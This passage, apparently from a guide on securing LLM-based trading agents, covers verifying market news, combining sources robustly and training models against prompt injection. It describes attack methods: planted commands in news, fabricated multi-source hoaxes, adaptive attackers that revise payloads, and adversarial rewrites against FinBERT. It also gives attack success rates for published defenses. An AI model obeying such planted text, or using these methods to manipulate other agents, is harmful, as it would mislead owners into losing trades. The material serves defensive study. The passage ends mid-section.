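On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3 percent just after 10 a.m. and recovered as news of the hoax emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). PolitiFact reports that the local fire department denied the explosion shortly before 10:30. No company would have had to file a report on such an event, so the fire department's statement was one of the few official sources an agent could have checked.

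### What the new EDGAR logins change

Under EDGAR's old system, everyone who filed for a company used the same access codes. The company could not easily tell who had made a filing, and it had to replace the codes for everyone to cut off one person, according to Mondaq's *The SEC Announces New Filer Access Procedures for EDGAR*.

The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) replaced this arrangement with EDGAR Next. Each person who files needs an individual account with Login.gov, a US government sign-in service with multifactor login. The company appoints administrators to manage its EDGAR account and must confirm every year that everyone with access still has its permission. The SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025) set 15 September 2025 as the compliance date.

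These rules mainly make it harder to misuse a real company's account, so a filing from that account is now better evidence that the company sent it. Break-ins are still possible, though. Companies can authorize outside firms to file for them, so an attacker who breaks into one of those firms might be able to file for several companies.

The rules do less to prevent a repeat of the Avon and Fitbit schemes, in which fraudsters filed fake bids from accounts in the names of sham companies. New filers still apply with a notarized form, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, and a fake notary stamp was enough in the Fitbit case. Individual logins may make such a fraudster easier to trace, but multifactor login does not prove that a bidder is real or has the money to pay.

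### When to wait for the company's own filing

An owner can check whether a claim, if true, would require the company to file a report. If it would, the agent should not trade on the claim until its software has fetched the filing from EDGAR and confirmed that the company's own account submitted it. Other claims remain unconfirmed unless a different official record supports them.

| Claim | Record required before any trade |
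|---|---|
| Quarterly results, restated accounts, bankruptcy, a signed merger agreement, the departure of a chief executive or finance chief | A filing from the company's own account |
| A takeover bid from an outsider | A filing from the target's own account, regardless of what the bidder has filed |
| A regulator's decision | The decision on the regulator's own website |
| An accident, an arrest, a supplier problem, a rumored investigation | Often none exists, so the claim stays unconfirmed |

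This rule would have blocked trades on the Emulex, Avon and Fitbit hoaxes, because none of those companies had filed anything to support the claims. It would also have blocked trades on the false bitcoin approval. The Lilly post and the Pentagon image would have remained unconfirmed.

The rule covers many of the claims that would help an attacker most. In Wang and Saxena's tests, when false reports about executives, insiders and short sellers changed a decision, they produced the intended trade 97 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for vague talk about a stock. An attacker who wants a particular trade therefore has reason to invent a specific event, which a defender can check more easily than vague talk.

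Waiting has a cost when the report is true. US companies generally have four business days to report a major event, although many file the same day. The target of a formal tender offer has ten business days to respond. Let f be the share of such reports that are false, L the average loss from trading on a false report, and d the average cost of waiting for the filing on a true one. Waiting is worthwhile when:

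f × L > (1 − f) × d

If trading on a false report costs 20 percent of the position and waiting to verify a true one costs 2 percent, waiting is better on average when more than about 9 percent of reports are false. For most retail agents, the cost of waiting is probably small, because the price has often absorbed genuine news before the agent can place an order.

The rule should apply to sales as well as purchases. An owner whose agent sold 100 Emulex shares at the low of the hoax would have received $4,300 for stock worth $10,575 by the close.

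## Checking a claim against other sources and market data

Many accidents, arrests and supplier problems leave no official record that an agent can fetch, so the agent needs independent confirmation before acting on a claim about one. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses software that tests trading agents on past markets. The software counts a story as confirmed once it finds an SEC filing, a company release, or coverage by two independent outlets. Deciding which outlets are independent takes most of the work.

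### Counting origins instead of articles

The check can start from the form that the quarantined model filled in for the Tarnwick Foods story. Besides the company and the event, the form should include the event's date and any figure that matters, such as the length of the delay. Two reports confirm each other only if these entries match, so an article about Tarnwick "reviewing its logistics" does not confirm a report that its warehouse is delayed.

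Ordinary code then uses the entries to search for reports from outlets whose identity it can verify. It should not rely on links in the original article, because an attacker would choose where those lead. For each report, the code records who owns the outlet and where the outlet got the claim. Agency credits and phrases such as "according to" often show the origin. If the origin remains unclear, the code should treat the report as a copy.

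Repeated coverage is common. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) grouped 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks into stories and found that 55 percent of the articles followed up a story that was already running. Their software turns each title and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups articles about the same stock and type of event when their embeddings are similar enough.

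This method finds articles about the same event, but a copied article and an independently reported one can look equally similar to the original. To tell them apart, the software can look for details that two reporters would rarely produce separately, such as an identical quotation or the same mistake.

Suppose the search finds six reports of the warehouse delay.

| Report | Owner | Origin of the claim | Adds a confirmation? |
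|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | Company A | Its reporter interviewed the site manager | Yes |
| Regional newspaper | Company A | Reprint of the local story | No |
| News aggregator | Company B | Rewrite of the local story | No |
| Finance website | Company C | A Reddit post | No |
| Blog | Private owner | The same Reddit post | No |
| Trade magazine | Company D | Its reporter spoke to the building contractor | Yes |

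These six articles contain two confirmations. Copying matters so much because it removes the benefit of a second source. Let p be the chance that an outlet falls for a given hoax on its own, and c the chance that the second outlet simply copies the first:

chance that both carry the hoax = p × [c + (1 − c) × p]

If each of two outlets has a 10 percent chance of carrying a hoax and they never copy each other, both carry it 1 percent of the time. If the second outlet copies the first half the time, the figure is 5.5 percent. If it always copies, the figure is 10 percent, the same as for one outlet.

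An attacker can also write all the articles. Lu and Zhang gave their planted articles different journalistic forms, such as a breaking report or an expert roundtable, so five of them could pass for the work of several newsrooms. About 4 of the 10 articles that one forecaster kept were planted, compared with nearly 4 of the 5 kept by the forecaster with the stricter relevance check. This higher share helps explain why the stricter forecaster was easier to manipulate.

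The number of confirmations should depend on the event. Where an official record should exist, the agent should still wait for that record, however many articles report the claim. For other events, an owner could start with these requirements:

| Claim | Confirmation before a trade |
|---|---|
| New product or contract | The company's own release, or one verified outlet with its own reporting |
| Accident or supplier problem | Two independent outlets, or one plus a statement from the company or emergency services |
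| Arrest of an executive | A court or police record, or two outlets that each name their own official source |
| Takeover or investigation reported only by unnamed sources | No number of articles is enough |

The last row is strict because ten outlets can all accurately report that a rumor exists without knowing whether it is true. These thresholds are based on judgment, not measurement. Wang and Saxena recommend corroboration across independent feeds but did not test it. Wang's experiments with the two-outlet rule included no planted text.

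### One judgment per document

When a model reads all the articles together, one dramatic story can affect how it interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with a method called isolate-then-aggregate. Their system, RobustRAG, splits the documents into groups and has the model answer the question from each group separately. In one version, software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps only those that appear often. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the documents again.

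RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers also proved that some answers would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in a limited number of documents. On one set of questions about current events, the system answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and the proof covered 38 percent. The gap between those figures roughly shows how much of the defense rests on tests rather than proof.

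Numerical forecasts are simpler to combine. Lu and Zhang's version, mentioned earlier, takes the median (the middle value when the forecasts are in order) and includes one forecast made without any article. Here is how planted articles might change seven forecasts, given in percent.

| Planted articles | Forecasts in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 25, 30, **30**, 35, 40, 45 | 30 |
| One | 20, 25, 30, **30**, 35, 40, 95 | 30 |
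| Five | 25, 35, 70, **80**, 85, 90, 95 | 80 |

One planted article controls one forecast, and the median does not depend on how extreme that forecast is. An average would have risen from 32 to 39. With up to three planted articles out of seven, the median stays within the range of the honest forecasts, but with four the attacker can set it. Even three can change a close decision. If the honest forecasts are 40, 45, 48 and 55, three very high ones move the median to 55, above the 50 percent line.

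In Lu and Zhang's tests, one planted article moved 18 percent of eligible forecasts across that line, compared with the 52 percent already mentioned for five articles. Even five articles did not always work, probably because the search missed some of them and others were unconvincing on their own. The method also improved accuracy on clean data, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, so an owner would have a reason to use it even if there were no attackers.

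However, the median discounts a true scoop as much as a hoax. If one local paper correctly reports a factory fire and the other six judgments don't reflect it, the median barely moves. An agent that uses this method will usually miss such events until more outlets report them.

Giving one vote to each independent origin, rather than to each article, would make a majority harder to manufacture. An attacker could still invent a separate source for every article, so the outlets' identities also need checking. Lu and Zhang recommend doing both, and having the system lower its confidence when sources disagree instead of committing to the median.

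### Giving reliable sources more weight

Later methods try to use the system's information about its sources. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) starts with a separate answer from each document, usually ten documents in all. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher.

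With GPT-4o-mini and one document containing a planted command, this method answered 70 to 76 percent of current-events questions correctly, depending on the document's rank. RobustRAG answered 68 to 70 percent correctly, and an undefended system 49 to 64 percent. In tests with 50 documents, a sampling version of the method also withstood attacks better than RobustRAG as the attacker's share of the documents rose to 40 percent.

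Shen and colleagues' method depends on honest documents contradicting the planted one, as they would if it named the wrong winner of an election. This assumption fails for breaking news, because yesterday's articles about a company cannot contradict a false report that police arrested its chief executive this morning. In these tests, the software discarded documents that could not answer the question, so there might be none left to contradict a new hoax. A trading agent should therefore require positive confirmation and never treat a lack of contradiction as support.

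Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate how far to trust each source from its record. They ask many sources the same factual questions and choose each answer by vote, counting every source equally at first. A source's reliability score is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. The software uses these scores to set new voting weights and repeats the process until the weights settle.

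In one example, two sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018 and a third dated it to November 2017. A plain majority vote picked 2018. A vote weighted by each source's estimated reliability correctly picked 2017, because the two sources for 2018 were rated 0.26 and 0.32 and the source for 2017 was rated 0.89. In simulations with nine sources, the weighted vote stayed accurate even when most sources were unreliable, while plain majority voting failed badly once more than four were.

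The method is weaker on fresh news. Hwang and colleagues tested it on claims by two politicians and on posts from an X account that shares breaking news. It judged about 94 percent of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80 percent of the posts. They attribute the lower figure to the shortage of other sources on recent events. They also warn that a hacked account keeps its good score until the next update. An attacker could earn a good score by publishing true stories for months before a false one. Because the first round counts all votes equally, a large group of colluding sites could vouch for one another.

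*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that much of this work assumes the attacker controls only a limited minority of the documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also calculates a limit on how far planted texts can shift the meaning of the combined material. This limit gives a trader only partial protection, because a small shift in meaning can still turn a hold into a sale.

### Comparing the claim with market data

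An agent has another source that most readers of the news lack, its own record of prices. That record is most useful for checking claims about the market itself. Suppose a post claims that a stock's relative strength index has fallen to 18, which many traders would read as a sign that it is due to recover. Software can calculate the index from the average daily gain and the average daily loss over the past 14 days:

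index = 100 − 100 ÷ (1 + average gain ÷ average loss)

If the average gain is 60 cents and the average loss is 50 cents, the relative strength index is about 55, and a post that gives a very different value is wrong. The prices must come from a different supplier than the claim, so that one compromised tool cannot fake both.

Ordinary code should do this comparison, because models do it unreliably. Wang and Saxena tested one set of invented indicators on five stocks, with the real indicators also in the prompt. The invented figures changed none of GPT-4o's decisions but 60 percent of those made by GPT-5, a newer reasoning model. Five stocks are too few to rank the two models, but the result is enough reason not to assume a more advanced model will notice when figures conflict.

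Liu and colleagues tried a broader check by giving their Bitcoin agent a summary of price history before each decision, so it could judge whether the news fit the market's recent behavior. The summary covers a period such as the past 30 trading days and draws on six measures: the price, the daily return, volatility over 5 days, the largest fall over 20 days, the gap between short-term and long-term trends, and a score for unusual movements. The software also finds similar past periods and describes what the price did next.

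With the summary, the attack changed 11 of 60 decisions instead of 16, which lowered its success rate from 26.67 to 18.33 percent. The share of planted items among those the agent retrieved also fell, from 69 to 41.66 percent. That share fell by 40 percent and successful attacks by only 31 percent, so the agent may have read fewer planted items without becoming any more skeptical of those it did read. The difference of five decisions is also small, and the main results include no run that combines the summary with genuine news alone, so they do not show how often the summary would make an agent ignore true reports.

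Price history is little help in checking a claim about a new event, such as an overnight arrest. Genuine surprises often clash with the recent trend, so an agent that discounted every report that went against the trend would miss the news that matters most.

### When a falling price confirms a hoax

An agent might instead wait to see whether the price moves as the report would suggest. This check fails when the price moves because other traders read the same hoax. In the earlier example, 300 agents sold a $20 stock and pushed it down 60 cents. Another agent that checks a minute later sees the 3 percent fall, takes it as confirmation and sells too, which makes the hoax look even more convincing to the next agent. Wang and Saxena warn of such correlated selling but did not simulate its effect on prices.

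How much a fall proves depends on how often hoaxes cause one. Let t be the share of such reports that are true, a the chance of a price fall after a true report, and b the chance of a fall after a false one:

chance the report is true after a fall = t × a ÷ [t × a + (1 − t) × b]

Checking a report against the price move that follows it becomes nearly worthless as more agents rely on the same feeds. Suppose 10 percent of anonymous reports of an arrest are true, and the price falls after 90 percent of those. If only 10 percent of the hoaxes cause a fall, a fall raises the chance that the report is true from 10 to 50 percent. If many agents sell on anything they read, so that 80 percent of hoaxes cause a fall, the chance rises only to 11 percent.

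Human traders can create the same loop when they trade on a false claim and the price move appears to confirm it. Anyone who checked Emulex's price just before Nasdaq halted trading would have found the stock down 59 percent because of a false press release. Reporters may then write about the fall and repeat the claim as its cause, producing more articles that all rely on the same original source.

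The agent should therefore ignore price movements after the first report. Earlier prices avoid the loop but are weak evidence. Wang found that in the hour before a headline, prices moved an average of less than 0.1% in the direction of the news, and finer-grained data showed no such movement. A movement that small is far too weak to confirm any single report, and an attacker could produce it by shorting the stock in advance.

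### What waiting costs

Finding a second source takes time, and the price may move before one appears. Wang measured how quickly prices moved in 2026 for ten large US stocks, comparing each with a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Within about an hour of a headline about earnings or company forecasts, the stock had moved 0.40 percent further than the fund in the direction of the news. After other news, it had moved 0.09 percent further.

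An agent that traded after that hour and held until the next day's close would have earned 0.41 percent on earnings and forecasts and 0.17 percent on other news, after costs. Results varied so much that neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, so an owner could not count on either. The estimated gain on earnings and forecasts after the hour was as large as the move during it, which does not quite support Wang's conclusion that the move was mostly over by the time an agent could trade. Trading within five minutes earned no measurable profit either, but that test covered only 58 trading days and 38 earnings or forecast events.

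These figures can go into the earlier rule for when to wait. If a trade on a false report loses 20 percent and an hour's delay costs 0.40 percent, waiting is worthwhile when more than about 2 percent of the reports are false. For other news, the threshold is below half a percent. Most headlines are routine, though, and a true report of a chief executive's arrest would probably move the price much further. If waiting on such a report costs 5 percent, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The share of false reports may well be higher than that among anonymous posts, but it should not be in an established newspaper.

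Slower agents may gain so little from news that a delay hardly matters. Wang ran two models that decided once every five trading days, with and without headlines, in three market periods. Removing every headline changed the total return by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). The interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit from news, but an agent that loses little without any news should lose even less by reading it a few hours late.

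Delaying a sale also appears to cost little in these data. After bad news about a stock the agents held, the stock beat the S&P 500 fund by an average of 1.09 percent over the next 20 trading days. This average makes waiting look better than it is, because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today. A company that collapsed after a true report of fraud would not be on it. With smaller companies, waiting will probably cost an owner more on the rare occasions when the worst news is true.

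Rumors are the clearest case in which waiting for confirmation removes the profit. Kargarzadeh and colleagues studied 18,618 reports they classed as rumors. On the day of the rumor, the stock moved an average of 0.36 percent in the rumored direction, after adjusting for the wider market. When a later report of the same type arrived without the rumor label, typically two trading days afterward, the stock moved only 0.01 percent that day. After takeover rumors, prices drifted against the rumored direction before and after the later report. The later report did not always confirm the same rumor, so the data can't be used to tell how many rumors were true. The results still suggest that an agent that waits for confirmation should not expect to profit from takeover rumors.

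A trading agent loses least by waiting when the news is about measurable results. Kargarzadeh and colleagues compared positive and negative news with neutral coverage of similar stocks. After news about earnings, dividends, company forecasts and analysts' actions, prices kept drifting in the direction of the news for weeks. After softer stories, such as product launches and leadership changes, prices tended to reverse their initial move. An agent that waits a day for confirmation can still catch part of the drift after measurable news, and may avoid buying at the peak after a softer story.

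An owner who rebalances a portfolio every month can wait a day or more for a second source. An agent that decides after the market closes and trades at the next open has more than 17 hours to check a claim without delaying the order. Strategies that follow earnings over several weeks can usually wait for the company's filing. Strategies that trade within minutes of a headline or buy on takeover rumors cannot wait for corroboration. A retail owner has little evidence that giving up either kind would mean losing a profit.

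## Choosing and training the model

The model has to read whatever gets past the source checks and decide how to respond. A more capable model can catch some false reports that conflict with other information in its prompt, though not reliably. Recent training has also made models much harder to command through planted text. Neither improvement lets a model tell whether a report is true when it has no other relevant information.

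### False reports and stronger models

Wang and Saxena gave the same five false reports to three OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. Each model made decisions on five stocks, three times per report. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| Technique | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concrete event (two reports) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
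| Talk of a shift in mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **All five reports** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute GPT-4o's two zeros to the prompt, where the model could find real indicators that conflicted with the false reports. A report that police arrested the chief executive overnight would not conflict with anything in the prompt. Prices and moving averages don't show whether an arrest happened, and the model can't find that out by reasoning more.

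This explanation is sound, but GPT-5 shows that a model that can notice a conflict may still not act on it. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 45 percent would score zero on five independent stocks about one time in twenty.

Reports of concrete events changed 43 percent of GPT-5's decisions overall, but none on Apple and Microsoft, where it had planned no trade, and about 72 percent on the other three stocks. GPT-5 may have treated the Apple and Microsoft reports as unreliable, or it may have accepted them but had no shares to sell. An owner should therefore compare models using an agent that already holds the stock.

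These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and neither of Wang and Saxena's studies includes a model that recent. Their newest trading tests used inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash), so the results don't show how the strongest models would trade.

Wang and Saxena chose inexpensive models partly because a slow answer arrives after the price has moved. Speed matters less to an owner who already waits for corroboration, but cost may still matter. The two put one GPT-4o-mini decision at about $0.0005 and say that leading models cost 10 to 100 times as much per call. At those prices, one decision a day on each of ten stocks would cost about $13 to $126 a year, and the higher figure is 1.3 percent of a $10,000 account.

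### Flagged and unflagged reports

A model can look far safer in a test than it would be in use if the test labels false reports as adversarial, as Wang and Saxena found with GPT-4o-mini. They repeated the comparison on three other models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using the 12 event reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. They put flagged reports at the end of the news and blended ones at the top. Each figure covers 108 runs on Apple, Tesla and Nvidia and counts only changes of action.

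| Model | Flagged | Blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from appearing immune to changing almost half of its decisions in the blended condition. It still had the lowest rate, but its lead over GPT-4o-mini shrank from 34 points to 14. Both the label and the report's position changed between conditions, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The blended condition is the better guide for choosing a model.

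A defender cannot copy the flag, because only the experimenters knew which report was false. Labeling every item adversarial might lead Claude to ignore genuine news, while GPT-4.1-mini would probably trade as before. A label such as "publisher not verified", based on a provenance check, would be more useful, but Wang and Saxena did not test one.

### Training on good and bad answers

Robustness training starts with an ordinary exercise, such as a request to summarize an article about a retailer. A program inserts a command into the article, perhaps to recommend the stock. The desired answer is a plain summary, and the undesired answer adds the recommendation. StruQ, an early method, puts untrusted text in its own type of message and trains the model to give the desired answer. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train on both answers, using this loss:

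loss = −log σ(β × [log r(desired) − log r(undesired)])

Here r is the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these ratios. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the desired answer and halves that of the undesired one, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22.

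Training of this kind did well against fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then tested 12 published defenses with attacks designed for each one. They used programs that wrote an attack and revised it based on the defended system's response. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Some of the results for planted commands are below.

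| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacked examples | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
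| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Meta-SecAlign had reported that fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2 percent of the time. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the human attackers together broke every case.

These rates assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and many chances to practice. Someone who can only post on X does not see how a private trading agent responds, but they can practice on their own copy of a popular open-source design running the same model. The adaptive results are therefore a reasonable worst case for an agent built from a common design, and a good score on old attacks is only weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

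### Scoring each word

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the weakness to training that gives each answer a single score. A model often summarizes an article correctly but also obeys the command planted in it, and a single score doesn't identify which words were wrong.

In their method, the model being trained answers the attacked text, while a frozen copy of the original model sees the same text without the command. The copy rates each token, or word fragment, of the answer:

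score = log(probability given by the copy, reading clean text) − log(probability given by the trained model, reading attacked text)

Suppose the trained model gives a word of the genuine summary a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.6. The score is +0.18, so training makes that word slightly more likely. If the trained model gives a word that obeys the command a probability of 0.4 and the copy gives it 0.001, the score is −6, so training makes that word much less likely.

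Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on about 19,000 examples. They tested it with PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attacker can query the defended model but sees only its output. Because a strong defense blocks most attempts, the attacker is designed to learn from its rare successes.

| Training method | PISmith succeeds within ten tries, text tasks | Fixed attack succeeds, AgentDojo | Usefulness score, AgentDojo |
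|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Pairs of answers (Meta-SecAlign) | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| One reward per answer | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| A score per token (SecOPD) | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

The fall from 94 to 9 percent complicates Nasr and colleagues' explanation for the earlier failures. They argue that training on fixed attacks does not carry over to new ones, and that only training against attacks optimized as training proceeds has produced real robustness. SecOPD trained on simple, prewritten commands but resisted PISmith far better than the other methods. How a model learns from an attack may matter as much as how difficult the attack is.

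The evidence is weaker for agents that use tools. Peng and colleagues ran PISmith only on text tasks, and their 4.7 percent on AgentDojo comes from a fixed attack. On the same benchmark, Meta-SecAlign went from 2 to 96 percent once the attacker adapted. Peng and colleagues did not test trading decisions.

Training can also have side effects. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved but the trained model got wrong, even though its overall score on that test had risen. In 20 of them, the trained model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled the final answer. A similar error in a trading agent could produce an order for the wrong stock, so a trained model's orders still need to be checked.

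SecOPD also teaches the model to reason as if the planted command were absent. This keeps the command from influencing the answer, but the model's output no longer mentions that someone tampered with the article. Tampering is a good reason to distrust the rest of the article, so a separate detector should examine the original text. The method also needs software to put trusted rules and untrusted text in separate messages, so it does not protect an agent that receives its rules and the day's news as one block.

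### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. The operator's system message ranks highest, followed by messages from the developer and the user, then by text from tools. If a news tool returns a command that conflicts with the operator's rules, the model should follow the rules.

To practice this under pressure, OpenAI built an automated attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe. Attacker and defenders learn from each other through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A round has five steps:

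1. The training program chooses a task, a defending model and one place where the attacker may write, such as a search result.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises.
3. The program rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender reads the final text and continues its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

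Rewarding the model for completing its task matters because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to work. Training the attacker against several defenders also stops it from relying on a single trick.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9 percent of attacks in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. It resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent in tests on the strongest attacks and on task types excluded from training. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors keep some of these scores below 100 percent, but the lower scores mean that many attacks could still succeed.

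In one example close to trading, an agent was looking up which cryptocurrency token large investors were buying, and the tool's output contained an instruction to include bad security advice in the answer. GPT-5.4 repeated the advice, while GPT-5.6 ignored it and continued the search. The instruction was not meant to change a purchase, and Wallace and colleagues report no test on buy or sell decisions.

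### The laboratories' figures for 2026

AI labs publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table combines press reports of Anthropic's cards with OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red attacking agents that use tools | Below 4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacker, coding | 7.03% of attempts; 2.09% with safeguards |
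| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Opus 5 results and compares them with Opus 4.8. The coding figures come from VentureBeat, whose headline gives a rate of 31 percent for Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards. Professional testers attacked the browser agent, while an automated tool attacked the coding agent, which may explain part of the gap between the browser and coding results.

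These rates are low, but an attacker can post more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 56 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that resists one version of an attack tends to resist similar ones. GPT-5.6's result may overstate its resistance, because it had trained on attacks from the same attacker. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

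The safeguards in these tests may not come with the model. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, but a trading agent that calls the model from other software may lack some of that protection. An owner should ask which safeguards apply to their connection and look for the figure measured with only those safeguards. Newer models have their own cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's November card, which has a section on injection in agents.

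None of these figures measures whether a model believes false reports. GPT-5.6 resists planted commands well, but its inexpensive version, Luna, usually sold on the unsourced headline about an investigation. Luna may not have had exactly the same training as the model OpenAI tested. Even so, selling on that headline doesn't break any rule about whose instructions to follow, so training a model to resist commands does little to discourage it.

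### Attacks on financial models

Small financial models need their own tests, because their weaknesses depend heavily on the attack. Liu, Li and colleagues attacked FinBERT, a small model that scores the tone of financial text, in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. Their program used FinBERT's internal calculations to find text that changed its answer, and a second model rewrote that text as fluent English. On positive posts about news events, the attack succeeded 93.4 percent of the time. TextFooler, an older method, succeeded 8.7 percent of the time, so testing with it alone would have made FinBERT look robust.

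The attack also hurt agents built on larger models. It reduced the accuracy of FinRobot, running on Qwen3-8B, from 89 to 36 percent on financial tasks. This drop in accuracy does not show how many orders would change or how much money an owner would lose.

Adversarial training could help here by adding attacked sentences to the training data with their original labels. A sentence about falling earnings remains negative when an attacker adds distracting text, so the correct answer is known. To follow the advice of Nasr and colleagues, the trainer would search for new attacks against the latest version of the model in every round:

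training goal = make the average over all sentences of [the largest loss any allowed attack can cause] as small as possible

The protection covers only the kinds of attack the trainer allows for. It also doesn't stop false news, because even a perfectly trained tone model would score a hoax reporting bad news as negative and pass it on.

### Teaching doubt without losing real news

SecOPD teaches a model to answer as though the planted text were absent. That is right for a command in a news article, which a trading agent should never obey, but it would be a mistake to train the agent the same way on false reports. A model trained to ignore false reports of arrests would learn to ignore true ones too, because they can have the same wording.

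Labeling each report true or false does not solve this, because the model's level of doubt will reflect the mix of examples the trainer chose. Suppose a training set contains 100 reports with the same wording, half of them true. The best the model can do is give each one a 50 percent chance of being true. If only 10 percent of such reports in the feed are true, the model will trust them far too much.

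A better approach is to base the desired answer on the evidence available when the agent reads the report, whatever later turns out to be true. A training set could include these cases:

| What the agent receives | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| A genuine article with a planted command | Use the article's facts with caution, ignore the command and report it |
| A genuine story that quotes a command used in an attack | Use the story as news |
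| An unsupported report of an arrest, later proved false | Ask for confirmation |
| An unsupported report of an arrest, later proved true | Ask for confirmation |
| The same report with a matching court record | Treat the arrest as confirmed |

The two unsupported reports have the same desired answer, so the model doesn't have to guess which one is true. The case with the court record teaches it that an arrest can be a good reason to trade. The software must supply its source-check results as separate fields, because a model trained to trust the words "court record" in an article would also trust them in a forged article.

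The reward for waiting can follow the earlier rule for when to wait, which weighs the loss from trading on a false report against the cost of delaying a trade on a true one. If training punishes trades on false reports but never rewards trades on true ones, the model's safest policy is never to trade on any report.

Models can already request confirmation in some cases, as Luna did with the explosion hoaxes. Training would have to extend this behavior to ordinary company news, but neither SecOPD nor GPT-Red was designed to do that.

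Any such training should also preserve the skepticism a model already has. When Wang and Saxena gave their agent a false report about the wrong company, only 7 percent of decisions changed on average. They recommend measuring this skepticism and protecting it whenever further training affects how a model reads news. A trainer can do so by giving the model the same wrong-company reports before and after training, along with genuine, well-supported reports that should still lead to a trade.

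## Dividing the decision among several agents

An owner can split the trading decision among several agents in the hope that one catches what another misses. How well this works depends on what the agents pass to one another. The agent that places the order may receive a cautious summary of a false report, or the same report with the apparent backing of three analyst agents.

### Five arrangements

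```
Chain
  news analyst --> risk evaluator --> trader --> order

Aggregator
  accounts analyst  --+
  chart analyst     --+--> aggregator --> trader --> order
  sentiment analyst --+

Debate
  analyst A <--> analyst B <--> analyst C   (two rounds)
  full record of the debate --> trader --> order

Majority vote
  analyst A: buy   --+
  analyst B: hold  --+--> count --> hold
  analyst C: hold  --+

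Peer revision
  three reports --> each analyst reads the others and revises
  three revised reports --> decision agent --> order
```

Ordinary code can count the votes, but every other step is a model call.

### A cautious summary or an apparent consensus

Wang and Saxena gave the same false reports to a single agent and to three kinds of team, each ending in the same trader prompt. They used eight stocks and one report for each of their five techniques, and ran each combination five times. The table shows how often the action changed.

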